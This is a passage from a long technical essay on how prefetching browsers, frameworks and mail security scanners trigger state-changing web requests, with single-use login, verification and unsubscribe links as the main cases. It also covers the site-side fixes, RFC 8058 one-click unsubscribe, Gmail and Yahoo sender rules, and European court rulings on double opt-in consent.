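A prefetch under these rules still carries the session cookie when the link leads to the same site. Chrome doesn't prerender pages on other sites, and it prefetches them only if the user has no cookies for that site, so an attacker's page can't use speculation rules to make a logged-in request to the notes site. One commenter on Jason Fried's post had feared that Web Accelerator would follow hidden links on a hostile page into applications where the user was logged in.

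Within a site, safety depends on whoever writes the rules. MDN lists addresses that a site shouldn't prefetch. They include links that sign the user out, switch the language, add a product to a cart or make the server text a one-time code to the user's phone. Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) advises that state changes such as signing out shouldn't be GET links, but adds that "sadly this is not uncommon on the web". Its sample rule covers every address on the site except `/logout`:

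```
"where": {
  "and": [
    { "href_matches": "/*" },
    { "not": { "href_matches": "/logout" } }
  ]
}
```

A rule of this kind is safe only if its list of exceptions is complete. If a programmer later adds `/notes/delete/17` and forgets to extend the list, the browser may prefetch it. MDN suggests looking for forgotten addresses in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Allowing prefetching only for a short list of pages known to be safe avoids the problem but gives up much of the speed.

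#### Prefetching by default

Many site owners never write rules because their software does it for them. WordPress has prefetched links by default since version 6.8. WordPress' *Speculative Loading in 6.8* (2025) says that it switches prefetching off for logged-in users, skips addresses with a query string, and waits until the visitor starts to click. In *Add speculative loading support*, the discussion that led to the feature, flixos90 explained that the first two restrictions are there because plugins may have "action links" that change something when a visitor opens them.

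The question-mark rule returned twenty years after Web Accelerator, and it still misses action links that have no question mark in their addresses. WordPress acknowledges that plugins can give their action links path-style addresses, and asks plugin programmers to exclude those links themselves. It also turns prefetching off on sites where ordinary pages have question marks in their addresses, because the rule couldn't tell action links from ordinary pages there. Default prefetching therefore runs on sites that use path-style addresses, where a plugin's action links are most likely to have them too.

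Switching prefetching off for logged-in users is the more important restriction, because it removes most, though not all, of the permissions a prefetch could use. Shops commonly use a cookie to track a visitor's cart before the visitor has an account, so a prefetched link such as `/cart/add/socks` could still change that cart. WordPress's own example of an action link is adding a product to a cart.

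The third restriction, waiting for the click to start, makes unwanted requests rare because, according to WordPress, the visitor is then almost certain to open the page. But the prefetch can bypass a JavaScript confirmation. The browser sends it when the visitor presses the mouse button, while the code that shows an "Are you sure?" box runs only after the visitor releases the button. If a site applied this setting to its delete links, the server could delete note 17 before the box appeared.

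WordPress may also start prefetching earlier. In *Speculative Loading*, westonruter has proposed the "moderate" setting for sites where WordPress detects caching, but the proposal is still open and has no assigned release. Under that setting, resting the pointer on a link is enough to trigger a prefetch. Site owners can already choose it, and the separate plugin that the feature grew out of has long used it by default, together with prerendering.

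Web frameworks also prefetch by default. The widely used Next.js does so on production sites when a link scrolls into view, and 37signals' own library, Turbo, has prefetched links on hover since version 8 in 2024. These requests come from the site's own pages, so they can carry the session cookie, and programmers have to mark the links that should not be prefetched. Hyvä's *speculation rules* documentation for online shop developers explains how to exclude `customer/account/logout` and cart actions.

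Cloudflare, which keeps copies of websites on servers around the world, has a prefetching feature that answers only from those copies and never passes the request to the site's own server, according to Chrome for Developers. A prefetch therefore can't run the site's delete code, whatever the address looks like. But a page made for one user, such as a list of private notes, normally has no shared copy and so loads no faster.

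#### What has gone wrong so far

Recent documentation contains many warnings about sign-out links and carts but few reports of actual losses. The repeated sign-outs from .Mac in 2005 are still among the clearest documented cases. Conffab's *Speculations about webperf*, a summary of a conference talk, mentions that a broad rollout at Shopify, which hosts online shops, uncovered browser bugs and unusual cases among its customers. It lists signing out and adding to a cart as general risks but does not attribute either to Shopify.

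One well-documented cart bug in WordPress differs from the one the warnings describe, because prefetching changed nothing on the server. In a GitHub discussion, a developer showed that moving the pointer over the small cart at the top of a shop's page made the browser prefetch the full cart page. If the shopper then removed an item from the small cart and opened the full one, the item still appeared, because the browser displayed the copy it had saved before the removal. The developer proposed excluding the cart and checkout addresses from prefetching.

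## Single-use links and the mail scanners that open them first

Google Web Accelerator could delete a user's data because its requests carried that user's session cookie. A mail scanner has no such cookie, but it can still use up a single-use link because the secret token in the URL authorizes the request. Sites email these links to let people log in, reset a password, verify an email address or unblock an account.

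### From token to login

Suppose a user of notes.example asks to log in by email. The server generates a long random string, the token, and stores it with the user's account, an expiry time and a field that records whether anyone has used it. The publishing program behind Ghost's *Fixed SingleUseTokens being cleared on boot* makes its tokens from 24 random bytes, far too many to guess. The server then emails a link that contains the token. When someone opens the link, the server receives a request like this (with a longer token):

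```
GET /login?token=q7Xf2LmR9c HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
```

The server looks up the token, checks that it is unused and still valid, marks it as used and replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: /notes
Set-Cookie: session=c41e77
```

The last line gives a session cookie to the program that opened the link, whether or not that program is the user's browser. A link that verifies an address or unblocks an account works the same way up to this point, but it changes the site's database instead. That change remains even if the program that opened the link discards the reply.

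Sites limit a token to one use because links leak easily when people forward them or when they remain in mailboxes, browser histories and server logs. Auth0, which runs login systems for other companies' sites, lets its login links (often called "magic links") work once and for ten minutes by default, according to a reply in *Passwordless (magic link) setup issues* on its forum. By contrast, *Web password recovery* (2018) describes a password reset link from the shop rosegal.com that remained valid for at least five months.

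### How scanners check a link

A scanner that only reads a message can miss a phishing page, because attackers hide the real destination behind redirects or load the harmful part with a script. Some scanners therefore load the page much as a browser would, as Suped, which sells email monitoring tools, explains in *Why are email security filters auto-clicking links in opt-in emails with Javascript* (2025).

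Safe Links is Microsoft's link scanner for business customers. By default it covers all recipients in any organisation with at least one licence for Defender for Office 365. According to Microsoft's documentation, Safe Links scans the links in a message before delivery, and Microsoft recommends holding the message until the scan is finished. Safe Links also compares addresses with a list of known malicious ones, so a scan doesn't always involve opening the link. But when Microsoft's filters find a message or an address suspicious, they "detonate" the address at delivery, which means opening it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to observe what the page does.

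Safe Links also normally rewrites each link to point to a Microsoft server, with the original address stored in a parameter. When the recipient clicks, that server checks the address against the list and, if it finds nothing wrong, sends the browser to the site. If the address has no established reputation, Microsoft also opens it in a sandbox in the background. Every login link is a new address, so it may well have no reputation of its own, although Microsoft could also judge it by the site's domain. An organisation can turn off the rewriting, but Microsoft still scans links before delivery.

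Other scanners check outgoing mail for the sender. They may open a link before the recipient's mail system has received the message.

### Arriving second

The following timeline shows what happens when a scanner opens a login link at delivery. The times are invented.

| Time | Event | State of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | A user enters an email address on notes.example and asks for a login link | None yet |
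| 09:00:01 | The server creates a token and sends the message | Unused, valid until 09:10:01 |
| 09:00:04 | The mail scanner at the user's company opens the link; the server sends it a session cookie, which it discards | Used |
| 09:00:30 | The message appears in the user's inbox | Used |
| 09:01:15 | The user clicks the link and sees "This link has already been used" | Used |
| 09:02:00 | The user asks for a new link, and the scanner opens that one too | Used within seconds |

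The user has done everything correctly but can't log in. The error message doesn't help, because it suggests that they clicked twice or waited too long.

If the scanner checks the link when the user clicks it, the token is still unused at 09:01:15. The click then triggers two requests, one from the user's browser and one from the sandbox, and whichever reaches the site first uses the token. The same user may therefore get in one day and fail the next.

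Photo AI's *Outlook Safe Links breaks PhotoAI magic-login links*, a customer's report about the paid photo service, fits this second pattern. The customer describes clicking the rewritten link in Outlook and seeing "Invalid or expired login token". The customer then requested a new email, copied the rewritten link without clicking it, extracted the original address and opened that directly. This worked, so nothing had used the new token at delivery. In the first attempt, something must have used the token, or otherwise broken the login, between the click in Outlook and the browser's arrival at the site.

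### Reports of lockouts

Auth0's customers have described the problem for years. In the first post of *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a customer blames a security product from Mimecast. Another customer in the thread saw many requests from Microsoft's network addresses, and added that users who asked for several more links had their accounts blocked. A third reported that many corporate users, mostly on Outlook, couldn't log in by link but could with their personal Gmail addresses. Only the mail system differed between the two cases. Auth0's staff replied that a link could not work twice, and the thread ends with the suggestion to send a code instead.

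YU Yang (2019) asked on Microsoft's forum, in *O365 URL Scan/Safe Links impact to one-time URL*, whether the company's scanners would affect single-use links. Artem Krasovskyi answered in March 2023 that the scanner follows the link before the user does and renders the page, which breaks the link.

A developer reported on Drupal's issue tracker that Outlook.com had begun using a crawler called BingPreview, which used up one-time login links before their owners could click them. Another developer couldn't see how, since the links in Drupal's standard emails open a form and aren't used up until someone presses its button. The reporter's site had been altered to skip the form. Drupal also has a direct version of the link, with `/login` at the end, which BingPreview could use up because it logs the visitor in immediately. Drupal's command-line tool prints these direct links, and administrators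 send them to colleagues by email or chat.

The fault was still appearing in April 2026, when Aurélien reported in *Magic Link token automatically consumed* (2026) that about nine in ten login links failed in an application built on Appwrite, a service that provides logins and databases to developers. The logs showed that a program identifying itself as Firefox on Windows, at an IP address in Finland, had already opened each failed link. Aurélien was using an iPhone in France. A mail scanner would explain this, but nobody in the thread established what the program was.

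Threads like these show that the fault exists but not how common it is. People rarely post about a login link that worked, and one post can represent a single user or a whole company. Aurélien's figure of nine in ten comes from one application. Most posters also inferred the scanner's involvement from the timing or the network address rather than observing it directly.

### When the action succeeds without the person

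The user gets locked out because the scanner received the session cookie the user needed. If the link changes the user's account, the scanner's visit can complete the action, and the user then sees an error even though the action succeeded.

Auth0 blocks an account after repeated failed logins and emails the owner a link to unblock it. In *Getting Authentication error "URL can be used only once"*, naresh.seth reports that the link produced an error in Outlook but worked in Gmail, and that the account was unblocked in both cases. In *microsoft safelinks unlock the user before page load*, htunc describes the same result on another site. Approval links can fail this way too. The Plugin People tell customers in *Security Scanners consuming one time links* that an approval may go through even though the approver sees a warning that the token "has already been consumed".

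In the approval case, the error is mostly a nuisance, because the scanner opens the link when the approver clicks it, and the approver has already decided. A scan at delivery is more serious, because the scanner could approve a request that nobody has read, or unblock an account before its owner learns of the failed logins that caused the block.

The same thing happens with address verification links, which sites send to check whether the person registering can read mail at the address they gave. Auth0's support article *Safelinks process* explains that a scanner's GET can trigger the verification and use up the link, so the real user gets an error. In this example the user did own the address, so the site's conclusion was correct, but it was based on the scanner's request. Auth0 has applied a remedy to all its customers by default since July 2022.

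#### Registering with someone else's address

The conclusion is wrong if an attacker started the registration. Suppose Dana has no account on the notes site and works at company.example, where a scanner opens every link at delivery.

1. An attacker registers on notes.example with Dana's email address and a password that the attacker chooses.
2. The site emails a verification link to Dana.
3. The scanner opens the link, and the site marks the address as verified.
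4. The attacker logs in with the chosen password.

Dana may later see the message and ignore it, as people usually should when they didn't ask for one, but by then the attacker already has an account that the site treats as Dana's. The attacker can use it to deceive other users. If the site lets anyone with a verified company.example address join the company's shared notes, the attacker can also read those.

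The attack works only if the attacker has another way into the account, in this case the password. If the attacker had requested a login link for an account Dana already had, the scanner, not the attacker, would have received the session cookie. But some login systems log in the device waiting to log in as soon as anyone opens the emailed link, so the scanner's visit would let the attacker in. Trusona, which sells login software, warned of this kind of fraud and added a second click to the registration process in its mobile app.

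#### Two cases with real sites

Spammers have exploited mail scanners that open activation links. BuddyPress, an add-on that turns a WordPress site into a social network, used to activate a new account as soon as anyone opened the link in its activation email. In the ticket *Do not activate user accounts automatically with one click*, vimes1984 reported that a web hosting company's spam filter was following the links in outgoing mail and activating accounts. About three years later, the BuddyPress developer boonebgorges wrote in the same ticket that the problem had appeared on two clients' sites within six months. On at least one of them, a spammer had registered accounts with addresses at a domain known to be scanned, waited for the scanner to activate them, and logged in.

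Developers of Joomla, another program for building websites, disagreed about whether this was a security problem. PhilETaylor (2022) had reported it to Joomla's security team, which replied in October 2021 that the emailed link ensured that an address existed and that only its user could prove it. In March 2022 PhilETaylor tested this on a server whose outgoing mail passed through a spam scanner. The site logged a GET for the activation link and, within the same second, a GET for the login page that Joomla redirects to. The scanner had activated accounts for addresses that PhilETaylor had made up, so no owner could have clicked the links. A member of the security team then agreed that accounts could be activated without the owner of the address. The team saw at most a "very minor security issue" and said that a public fix was in progress.

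PhilETaylor's test supports the stronger view, at least for sites that rely on verification to keep out fake accounts. Anyone who found such a site could have created activated accounts in bulk without controlling any of the mailboxes.

*Invite tokens accepted and ROT13 transformed*, a report from users of the forum software Discourse, describes invitation links that created accounts without the invited people's knowledge. Each letter in the names and addresses on those accounts had been replaced with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The poster suspected that a link-checking program had altered the details in the link before opening it, but had not confirmed this.

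### Repairs

A company can fix this by exempting a site's links from scanning, as The Plugin People recommend. This suits an approval system used only within one organisation. A public site can't ask every recipient's employer to do it, and exempted links lose some protection against phishing. In Safe Links, adding an address to the list of those not to rewrite stops the scan before delivery, but Microsoft may still block the link when someone clicks it.

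The other repairs are changes to the site itself. They differ in whether they prevent both failures.

| Repair | Prevents lockout? | Prevents unattended actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Page that submits itself by JavaScript | Only if the scanner runs no scripts | Only if the scanner runs no scripts |
| Confirmation page with a POST button | Yes, unless the scanner presses the button | Yes, unless the scanner presses the button |
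| Typed code | Yes | Yes |
| Token that works several times | If the person opens the link soon enough | No |
| Link bound to the browser that asked for it | Yes, if the person uses the same browser | Yes |

Some sites instead try to recognise scanners and ignore their visits, which is unreliable because a scanner can look like an ordinary browser.

#### Ignoring HEAD requests

A narrower fix covers only HEAD requests, which fetch just the headers. In a bug report to Supabase, which provides databases and logins for applications, a developer proposed answering HEAD requests without using up the token. The developer believed that Office 365 checks links with HEAD requests. HTTP requires at least this much because HEAD is a safe method, but the change doesn't protect the token from scanners that send GET requests, like the one in PhilETaylor's log.

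#### Pages with a button, and pages that press it themselves

A confirmation page for the notes site could contain this form:

```
<form id="login" method="POST" action="/login">
  <input type="hidden" name="token" value="q7Xf2LmR9c">
  <button>Log in</button>
</form>
```

A scanner that opens the link receives the form and leaves the token unused. The user who arrives a minute later presses "Log in", and the browser sends the token in a POST. Some programmers want to spare the user that extra click, so they add a line that submits the form as soon as the page loads:

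```
<script>document.getElementById("login").submit()</script>
```

Auth0's staff once recommended a version of this in a reply to stefdelec on the company's forum. They suggested a landing page with a self-submitting form and expected scanners to stop there. This works against a scanner that only downloads the page's HTML. But a scanner that loads the page in a real browser engine also runs the script, which submits the form without any user action. The scanner sends the same POST and token that the user's browser would, and the server marks the token as used. Suped describes this in newsletter sign-ups, where the scan confirms a subscription that nobody asked for.

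Changing the method from GET to POST does not protect a single-use link if a script can send the POST automatically. In *Shifting Cyber Norms*, Bert Hubert writes that operators of sites and scanners long understood that software could visit links with GET but should not send a POST unless the user wanted it. His essay is about Microsoft's mail security sending POST requests as well. A self-submitting page can cause a scanner to send such a request even if the scanner isn't programmed to press anything.

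Without the script, there is still a smaller risk that a scanner will press the button itself to see where it leads. Suped says that a button reduces accidental confirmations but doesn't guarantee that a human pressed it.

Supabase's *Email Templates* suggests a page whose button holds the original confirmation link, which the page takes from its own URL. Because that link still acts on a GET, a scanner that follows links on a page or extracts URLs embedded in other URLs could trigger it without pressing the button. A button that submits a form by POST avoids this.

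BuddyPress adopted the form in December 2017 with *Changeset 11766* (boonebgorges, 2017). After the change, opening `/activate/12345` filled in the activation key, and the visitor had to submit the form to activate the account. The code still accepted a key from the query string of a GET request to keep sites with older page templates working, so opening `/activate?key=12345` would still have activated the account. The ticket had begun with a link in exactly that format, though newer activation links put the key in the path.

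#### Typed codes

Supabase also suggests emailing a six-digit code for the user to type into the site. A scanner can open every link in the message without affecting the code, and it wouldn't normally copy the code into a form, though an AI agent with access to the mailbox could. The user types the code on the page where the login began, so that browser gets the session cookie even if the user read the message on a phone.

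Short codes are easier to guess than links. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting into a given account. An attacker who makes five guesses on each of 200,000 accounts will get into about one of them on average. The site therefore has to limit attempts on each account and watch for guessing across many accounts.

Attackers can also trick people into giving a code away. *Web password recovery* describes an attack that starts with a password reset for the victim's account. The attacker then messages the victim to ask for the code that is about to arrive. The same trick works with links if the victim pastes one into the attacker's page, so it is not a reason to prefer links over codes.

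Codes also take more effort to use. vimes1984 rejected a similar suggestion for BuddyPress, to put the key and the link on separate lines of the email, because it would confuse some users.

#### Tokens that work more than once

Ghost lets a login link work up to three times. The link expires after 24 hours if unused, or ten minutes after its first use. Ghost originally allowed only ten seconds after the first use, which is enough when a scanner checks the link as the user clicks it. It extended this to ten minutes because scanners were opening links when the email was delivered.

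The user in the timeline, who clicked 71 seconds after the scanner, would now get in, but one who waited until 09:30 would not, because the scanner's visit at 09:00:04 started the ten-minute limit. If a scanner opens the links in every message at delivery, a link advertised as lasting a day lasts ten minutes in practice. Scanners can also exhaust the limit of three uses. A scan at delivery and another at the click would leave the person one use, and a third scan would remove it.

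Allowing a link to be used more than once also does not stop a scanner from triggering its action. If the link verifies an address, the scanner's visit still verifies it, and the person who clicks afterwards sees a success message instead of an error.

A reusable link is more useful than a single-use one to a stranger who finds it. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Silent Spill* that email providers and company security systems often forward suspicious links to scanning services, which may then list them in public reports. They collected about 6.1 million URLs from such services, web archives and text-sharing sites, and found 26 publicly accessible password reset links. They didn't trace those links back to mail scanners. But if a scanner published a login link within Ghost's ten-minute window, strangers could still use it, whereas a single-use token would no longer work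 because the scanner had already used it.

#### Links tied to one browser

The site can also require that the link be opened in the browser that requested it. When the user asks for a login link, the notes site gives the browser a cookie with a random value and stores that value beside the token. When a request for the link arrives, the server checks both the token and the cookie. A scanner has the token but no cookie, so the server refuses its request, even if the scanner runs scripts and presses buttons. The server must not mark the token as used when it refuses a request.

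The cookie needs SameSite=Lax rather than Strict so that the browser still sends it when someone clicks the link in webmail. Microsoft similarly warns that people who open a link in its chat program Teams may have to log in again if the site relies on Strict cookies.

Binding a link to the browser that requested it is meant to prevent lockouts, but it causes them for the many people who open the message in a different browser. They may request the link on a laptop and read the mail on a phone, or their mail program may open links in its own browser. A site therefore needs a fallback, such as a typed code. Binding also doesn't stop an attacker who starts a reset and gets the link from the victim, because the attacker already has the matching cookie. It can't protect invitations or approval requests either, because the recipient never requested them in a browser.

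## Unsubscribe and subscription links: when opening a link counts as consent

Companies that send newsletters often treat opening the link in a confirmation email as a decision to subscribe, and opening the unsubscribe link as a decision to unsubscribe. When a mail scanner opens either link, the company records a decision the recipient didn't make.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group described this mistake in 2004, a year before Google Web Accelerator appeared. Its finding compares two ways to confirm a mailing list subscription. In both, a user asks to join and the list software emails them a link. The link should open a confirmation page, but in the incorrect design, opening it completes the subscription.

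Jacobs considers a mail program that prefetches pages to speed up browsing. With the incorrect design, the program would confirm the subscription without the user's knowledge or consent. Jacobs attributes the fault to the server, in line with the finding's no-obligation principle.

The user in this example had asked to join, so an early confirmation would do little harm. It matters more when somebody else has entered the address, as when the attacker registered with Dana's.

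### Why leaving a list took two clicks

Since 1998, senders have been able to put an unsubscribe address in List-Unsubscribe, an email header that mail programs can read but don't normally display. It can hold an email address, a web address or both. According to *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), the standard also known as RFC 8058, anti-spam software often fetches every web address in a message's headers, and the sender has no mechanical way to tell such a request from a person's. Senders therefore made the web address open a page with a confirmation step.

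Filters open unsubscribe links to check for malware. As Levine explains in CircleID's *One-Click Unsubscription*, a criminal could send deliberately dull spam with a fake unsubscribe link that leads to malware. A filter that skipped such links would miss the attack.

The confirmation page prevented accidental removals but made leaving a list harder. People who find unsubscribing too difficult tend to press the "junk" button until the messages stop, and mail systems are more likely to put a frequently reported sender's messages in the junk folder. Senders and mail system operators therefore wanted a junk report to also unsubscribe the recipient. The confirmation page blocked this because a mail system makes the request in the background, with nobody viewing the page to confirm it.

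Mail systems had tried other methods. Levine writes that software for filling in the confirmation pages worked poorly because the buttons varied so much. Unsubscribing by email worked on a small scale, but Gmail or Yahoo could easily overwhelm a smaller system with automated messages. Some mail systems sent junk complaints back to senders, but often removed so much detail that the sender couldn't tell whom to unsubscribe.

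### The one-click header

Levine worked out a solution with people at Gmail, AOL and Optivo, a German bulk email company. The sender adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post. Moved to the notes site, the simplest example in RFC 8058 looks like this:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://notes.example/unsubscribe/k3Vn8TqZ>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

A mail program that finds both headers can display its own "Unsubscribe" button. When the user presses it, the mail program or the provider's server sends this request:

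```
POST /unsubscribe/k3Vn8TqZ HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 26

List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

The notes site looks up `k3Vn8TqZ`, finds the subscriber and the list, and removes the subscriber without further confirmation. If a scanner or a person opens the same address with GET, the site returns a confirmation page instead. Levine notes that most web servers can handle both methods in the same code. As with the delete form, that code has to check which method it received.

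Levine and Herkula also require the body of the POST to contain the same key and value every time. If senders could choose its contents, an attacker could put another site's address in the header and use the mail system to submit a form there with values of the attacker's choice. The fixed text is also an intent signal, a machine-readable mark on a request showing that a user asked for the action.

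The message must carry a valid DKIM signature that covers both headers. DKIM lets the receiving system check which domain signed a message and whether the signed parts have changed since. This prevents anyone handling the message in transit from adding or replacing the unsubscribe address undetected. If the signature is missing, the mail system shouldn't offer one-click unsubscribing for that message.

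A spammer can still sign a message of their own and put another list's unsubscribe address in it. Suppose the notes site used an address that anyone could work out:

```
/unsubscribe?list=news&user=dana@company.example
```

The spammer could send Dana a message with this address in its header. If Dana reported the spam and agreed to unsubscribe, the mail system would remove Dana from the notes site's newsletter. The spammer could also skip the email and send the POST directly. The address should therefore contain an identifier that is hard to guess, such as `k3Vn8TqZ`, and the server should check it. Anyone who can read a message containing the identifier can still unsubscribe its recipient.

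The request must not include cookies or any other login information. Levine and Herkula are concerned about privacy, because a cookie could let the sender connect the request with the person's earlier visits to the site. The server doesn't need a cookie, since the URL identifies both the subscriber and the list.

The server must not reply with a redirect. Many browsers have turned a redirected POST into a GET, and a GET would only fetch the confirmation page. The reader would stay on the list even though they had pressed the button.

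Finally, the mail system must not send the POST without the user's consent. Levine and Herkula don't specify when or how it obtains that consent. They also expect mail systems to use the method for closed and abandoned mailboxes, where nobody is present to press a button, so any consent would have to come earlier. The sender's server can't check for consent, because it receives the same 26 characters whether a person pressed the button or a program sent them unprompted.

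The method therefore depends on scanners sending only GET requests, not POST requests. Levine acknowledged that not everyone follows these rules, and Hubert later described Microsoft's mail security sending POST requests too. Moosend, which sells email marketing software, tells customers that a confirmation screen stops about 98% of false unsubscribes. It also says that some aggressive security systems process the List-Unsubscribe header and bypass the screen.

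### Links in the message body

RFC 8058 covers only the unsubscribe link in an email's header. Marketing emails usually have a second unsubscribe link at the bottom, and a scanner may open it along with all the others. If a GET request to that link is enough to unsubscribe, the scanner removes the reader from the list.

Al Iverson, who writes about email delivery, reports in Spam Resource's *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* having seen automated link opening unsubscribe people "too many times". Iverson doubts that it happens in the millions. But it tends to happen when a company sends a campaign to its own staff, and the first person to notice may be a chief executive who has stopped receiving the messages. Iverson recommends showing a confirmation page in response to a GET request and unsubscribing the reader at once when a mail program sends a POST request.

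Forwarding can cause a removal that is harder to trace. *How One-Click Unsubscribe Can Wreck Your Email Marketing List* (Penn, 2019) describes a loyal reader who forwards a newsletter to a friend at another company. The unsubscribe link in the forwarded copy still identifies the original reader. When the security system at the friend's company opens the link, the sender removes the original reader, who has no idea why the newsletter stopped. This can happen even if the reader's own mail system doesn't scan links.

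The problem persisted after RFC 8058. BVDW's *Bots im E-Mail-Marketing* (2024), a leaflet from the German digital industry association, warns that automatic clicks cause unwanted unsubscribes and shrink mailing lists. It recommends a second confirmation, or a page where readers choose which messages to keep. Neither Iverson nor BVDW gives a count, and email marketers have a commercial interest in making people reconsider before they unsubscribe. Still, the same mechanism uses up login links, and the evidence for that includes server logs.

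### What Gmail and Yahoo require

The one-click header was optional for seven years. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began enforcing new rules for bulk senders. The rules require one-click unsubscribing for marketing messages, but Yahoo didn't enforce that requirement until June 2024, and Google gave senders who already had an unsubscribe link until 1 June to add the headers. Transactional messages, such as password resets and order confirmations, are exempt.

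Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and Yahoo's *FAQs* set out the details:

| | Gmail | Yahoo Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Senders of close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Senders of a "significant volume", with no published threshold |
| What they must add | Both headers from RFC 8058 | A List-Unsubscribe header, preferably as in RFC 8058 |
| Time to remove the reader | 48 hours | Two days |
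| Unsubscribe link in the message body | May open a preferences page | May open a preferences page |
| Penalty for breaking the rules on unsubscribing | Google won't help with delivery problems | Yahoo may reject the mail or put it in the spam folder |

A sender who reaches Gmail's threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google doesn't count a header URL that leads to a landing page as one-click unsubscribing, because the POST request itself has to complete the unsubscription. It does allow a landing page for the link in the message body, where Iverson and BVDW want one. A sender can therefore meet Gmail's requirements without letting a scanner's GET request unsubscribe readers.

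Google tightened its enforcement in November 2025 and now warns that it may temporarily or permanently reject mail that breaks its rules. This seems to affect the one-click rule less than the others. Google lists rejection as a penalty only for faults such as missing authentication, and according to its FAQ, Gmail doesn't automatically reject a message or mark it as spam for lacking one-click unsubscribe. The indirect penalty may be larger, since readers who can't easily unsubscribe are more likely to report the sender.

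### What a confirmation click proves

Google's *Email sender guidelines* also advise senders to confirm each address before subscribing it. The usual method is double opt-in, in which a person enters an address on a website and then clicks a link that the sender emails to that address. According to bevh, a German trade association for online retailers, double opt-in is meant to ensure that the person who consents owns the address.

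In Europe the click also serves as legal evidence. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. In June 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the car buyer Noi Compriamo Auto €45,000 in a case that was largely about this duty. A person who had received the company's advertising denied ever agreeing to it. The company said partners had collected the consent on other websites, and produced registration logs with a date and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

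The Garante found the logs insufficient and described double opt-in as a minimum standard for documenting consent. CMS's *Opt-in?* (2025) interprets the decision as setting a standard of diligence, not an explicit legal requirement. DLA Piper (2025) considers it unclear whether double opt-in is now compulsory in Italy and notes that the GDPR doesn't mention it. According to Testa's *Italy's DPA fines Verisure Italy S.r.l. for unsolicited marketing* (2026), the Garante suggested double opt-in again in a 2026 case against the alarm company Verisure.

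This standard is weak because it relies on a logged click, which an email scanner can also produce. Spirit Legal's *Illegal advertising emails despite double opt-in and confirmation request?* advises companies to record when the person registered, their IP address, the text of the confirmation email and the time of the confirmation. If a GET request is enough to confirm the subscription, a scanner that opens the link can complete this record. The company then has all the recommended evidence for a subscription that the owner of the address never saw, though the record proves only that the message reached a mail system that opens links.

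Marketers noticed this problem before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR & reporting*, a post on a forum for users of the marketing software Marketo, Grégoire_Miche2 (2018) pointed out that companies were using email clicks for double opt-in just as more people were seeing false clicks from link scanners.

None of the rulings described here concerns a click made by a scanner, but German courts have rejected similar evidence. In *Unzulässigkeit der Zusendung von Werbe-E-Mails an Privatpersonen ohne Einwilligung* (2021), the local court AG Neumarkt considered a company's claim that a man had agreed to advertising by double opt-in when he entered a prize draw in 2014. The company produced a list of data with an IP address, but no copy of the confirmation email. The court found the list worthless because nobody could connect the IP address with the man. It also held that a procedure can't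 prove consent if it leaves unclear whether the consumer made the declaration. A link that confirms on a GET arguably leaves this unclear whenever the recipient's mail passes through a scanner.

In an older case about a newsletter from an adult site, the sender argued that the confirmation had obviously come from a law firm's email account. The court wanted proof that the person who registered also owned the account, according to Osborne Clarke. Munich's higher regional court went further in 2012. Someone or something had followed the confirmation link sent to a tax adviser's office, but the sender still lost because it couldn't prove that the office had asked for the newsletter. The court treated even the first email, which contained the link, as unlawful advertising, according to GÖRG's *Die Entscheidung des OLG München zum Double-Opt-In-Verfahren* (2013). A local court in Kassel took the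 opposite view of such emails in 2022, according to Mondaq.

Even a genuine click may also fail to prove all the consent a sender wants. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that double opt-in by email doesn't prove consent to marketing calls (IAPP, *Two Federal Court of Justice decisions on opt-in requirements for marketers*, 2011). The phone number entered with the email address may belong to someone else.

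Pressing a button on a page is better evidence of consent than opening a link, but it doesn't settle what the person agreed to. Spam Arrest, an American service that blocked email until the sender verified themselves, sent each sender a link to a page that had a "verify" button with a contract below it. It sued an email marketer that had completed this step, but the claim failed, according to CircleID (2013).

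BVDW recommends a typed code instead of a link for newsletter sign-ups. A record that someone entered the code is much stronger evidence that a person read the email and wanted to subscribe.

### How easy unsubscribing has to be

A confirmation step makes unsubscribing harder, and the law limits how hard a sender may make it. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A separate EU rule, cited by the court in Neumarkt, lets companies advertise to existing customers by email only if every message gives them an easy, free way to refuse.

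An unsubscribe page with one button seems compatible with both rules, particularly if the reader joined by double opt-in, which took at least as many steps as leaving does. The case is weaker for a company that collected consent with one tick box.

A recent German judgment suggests that courts may treat even small obstacles as significant. OLG München's *Verstoß gegen Koppelungsverbot bei erzwungener Einwilligung in Erhalt von Newslettern bei Online-Shop* (2026) concerns a shopping club that emailed new members a single "Confirm" button, which both completed their registration and confirmed their consent to the newsletter. Members who didn't want the newsletter had to withdraw consent afterwards, through an advertising email or a separate message. The court considered withdrawing a considerable extra effort, given how quickly and inattentively people act online, and ruled that the consent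 wasn't freely given. The judgment doesn't rule out confirmation pages, because the case was about bundling two decisions and the club offered no way to refuse the newsletter at sign-up. But a consumer group could use the same reasoning against an unsubscribe page that takes several steps.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act requires a clear way to opt out. Suped contrasts this with the stricter one-click rule at Gmail and Yahoo. The Federal Trade Commission's rules under the act let a sender require a visit to a single web page, so a page with one button is acceptable under those rules. The sender can't charge a fee or require any information beyond the person's email address and opt-out choices.

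Because scanners open links, an unsubscribe page should have one confirmation button, but scanners don't justify any further steps. The link already identifies the reader and the list, so the page doesn't need to ask for a password or an email address. Levine mocks pages with instructions like "click here unless you want not to be removed". Such wording doesn't make the page safer, since a scanner that doesn't press buttons will also stop at a plain "Unsubscribe" button.

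## Who is responsible when an automatic request changes something

After Google Web Accelerator deleted people's data in May 2005, developers argued over whether Google or the sites were to blame. Those who blamed the sites reasoned as follows:

1. The HTTP standard makes GET a safe method, so a client that sends a GET isn't asking for a change.
2. A client may rely on the standard.
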